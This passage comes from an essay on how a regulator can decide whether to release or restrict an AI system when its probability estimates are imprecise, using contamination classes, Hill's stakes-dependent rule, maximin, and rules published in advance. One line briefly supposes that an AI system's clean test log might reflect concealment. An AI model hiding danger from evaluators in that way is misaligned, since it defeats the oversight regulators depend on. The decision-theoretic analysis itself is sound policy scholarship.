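| 3% | 10% | let it run | 0.07 | 3.6 |
| 0.38% | 1% | let it run | 0.006 | 2.6 |
| 0.38% | 10% | let it run | 0.10 | 29 |

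The first two rows start from the same prior, but which decision is more fragile depends on the class used. Measured by ε, restriction at a 1% threshold looks very secure, since overturning it requires giving two thirds of the weight to a prior of zero. Release at a 10% threshold looks weak, since 7% of the weight is enough to overturn it. Measured by k, release is slightly more secure than restriction, but the two are close.

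The difference arises because contamination can raise a small probability much further than it can lower it. The ε needed to overturn a release can never exceed the threshold, even if the base prior is zero, so at a threshold of 1% every decision to release will look fragile, whatever the evidence behind it. At the 10% threshold, the ε needed is 0.07 for one base prior and 0.10 for the other, a small difference given that their odds differ eightfold.

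Capping the contamination raises the smallest ε that could overturn a decision to release. With a 10% threshold and a base prior of 3%, that ε rises from 0.07 to 0.21 if no alternative prior may exceed 37%, and to 0.78 if none may exceed 12%. With the 12% cap, release at the 10% threshold looks more secure than restriction does at the 1% threshold. A published ε therefore means little unless the analyst also states what the contamination could be.

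For a single yes-or-no event, k is easier to interpret, because it equals the strength of the evidence that would bring the base prior to the threshold. A k of 3.1 means that evidence of safety with a likelihood ratio of 3.1 would be enough. If the system then fails the regulator's safety test, which has a likelihood ratio of 10, the k needed to overturn restriction rises to 31. But k doesn't show the possibility that the whole argument behind the base prior is worthless, which ε measures. Reporting both takes little extra work and prevents the analyst from choosing whichever makes the result look better.

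Hill's rule applies directly to these figures. Hill notes that contamination classes of increasing size around one prior are nested, so policymakers could decide in advance how large an ε each level of stakes requires. Restriction at the 1% threshold would then stand whenever the required ε was below 0.67. But someone must still choose the base prior, and an analyst who can no longer adjust the width may be tempted to adjust the prior instead.

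### When the set stays indecisive

Even if the regulator chooses the width honestly, the set may include probabilities on both sides of the threshold. The regulator can then proceed in several ways, each with drawbacks.

**Delay.** Free information is usually worth waiting for, but information about AI systems is seldom free. Suppose that holding a system back for one safety test costs 0.1 if the system is safe, and that the regulator will restrict it after a failure and release it after a pass. With losses of 1 for a false alarm and 99 for a miss, this plan has an expected loss of 0.15 if the system is safe and 49.5 if it is dangerous:

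| Probability of danger | Release now | Test first | Restrict now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 3% | 2.97 | 1.63 | 0.97 |

Testing first is better than immediate release at every probability in the narrow set, so the regulator can rule out immediate release, though immediate restriction is still the best action at 3%. If the loss from delay exceeded about 0.14, immediate release would be permissible again. With the wide set, it is permissible for any realistic loss from delay. If the system stays in use during the test, delay also exposes the public to the danger. Waiting is pointless if people disagree about what the test result would mean, as with the regulator's log.

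A reversible step, such as staged release or close monitoring, lets the regulator change course later. Hill observes that irreversible consequences raise the stakes. Under Hill's rule, a truly reversible step should therefore need less confidence, and a narrower set of priors may be enough to justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that suit a range of estimates supports the same conclusion. But withdrawing a licence comes too late if people have already copied the system or it has already caused a disaster.

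Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, adopt a framework with two rankings of the options. The first ranks one option above another only if every model in the set agrees, so it may leave some pairs unranked. The second ranks every option and guides the choice. Maximin can serve as the second ranking, and the highest estimate in the set will then largely determine the decision.

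With two actions, checking for agreement before applying maximin never changes the choice, because maximin agrees with the members of the set whenever they all agree. The check only shows a regulator whether they disagree. With more actions, applying another rule first can change the choice. In Troffaes's example with six bets on a coin, maximin alone chooses the bet that pays 2.35 either way. E-admissibility excludes that bet because it is not the best bet for any probability in the set. If the bettor applies E-admissibility first, maximin then chooses the bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, whose worst expected gain is slightly lower, at 2.28.

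The regulator could instead average the estimates and act on the result. If the average lies inside the set, this too makes the set irrelevant to a choice between two actions, because an action that is best under every member of the set is also best under the average. But the choice of averaging formula may then determine the action, as it did for the regulator's original two sources.

Some philosophers would use a single number from the start. John Broome, whom Bradley and colleagues quote, argues that policymakers who lack firm probabilities should still use expected value, with whatever probabilities they can find. Elga reaches a similar conclusion from the two bets on rain. Bradley and colleagues answer that policymakers may reasonably refuse to base an important decision on thin information filled out with guesses.

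Broome's advice is more persuasive for a regulator who must choose between two actions today, because either choice will imply some probability. Someone who acts on a pooled probability can still publish the set of priors beside it, so readers can see how much the decision depended on the pooling.

### What to fix and publish in advance

Hill's rule makes the set depend on the stakes. An analyst can still fix the set before the decision by publishing a schedule that assigns a set to each level of stakes, without yet knowing which system will come up. Two decisions with the same threshold can call for different sets, because the threshold is the ratio of the two losses, while the stakes reflect their size.

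Before anyone works out the losses for a particular system, the analyst should publish:

- the event and the date that all the estimates refer to, with a range for any conversion factor
- the rule for admitting estimates, including what happens to zeros, minimums and answers outside the floor or ceiling
- the nested sets, or the base prior and the type of class, with the names of the people who ordered or chose them
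- the schedule from stakes to sets, and a rule for grouping related decisions so that nobody can lower the stakes by splitting them up
- the likelihood ratios of the planned tests, or the range of them if experts disagree
- what the regulator will do if the set is indecisive, including how long a delay may last

Different people should do different parts of this work. Forecasters and researchers can order the sets without knowing the threshold, while elected officials or their appointees set the losses and the schedule. Hill recommends this division between experts and policymakers, and it makes it harder for one person to adjust the set to get a preferred answer. The protection is incomplete because anyone who knows the subject can guess roughly where the threshold will fall.

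The likelihood ratios belong on the list because an analyst can manipulate the interpretation of a test result just as they can a prior. An analyst who sees a clean log before deciding whether it indicates safety or concealment can move the set of probabilities in either direction. If the experts can't agree on a range for the ratios beforehand, the regulator learns before paying for the test that the result may not settle the question.

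Once the decision is made, the analyst can also report the smallest ε and k that would have reversed it. The analyst will sometimes have good reason to change the set, such as a new survey or a mistake in an old one. If a change takes effect only from the next decision, and the analyst publishes that decision under both the old and new sets, readers can see whether the change altered the outcome.
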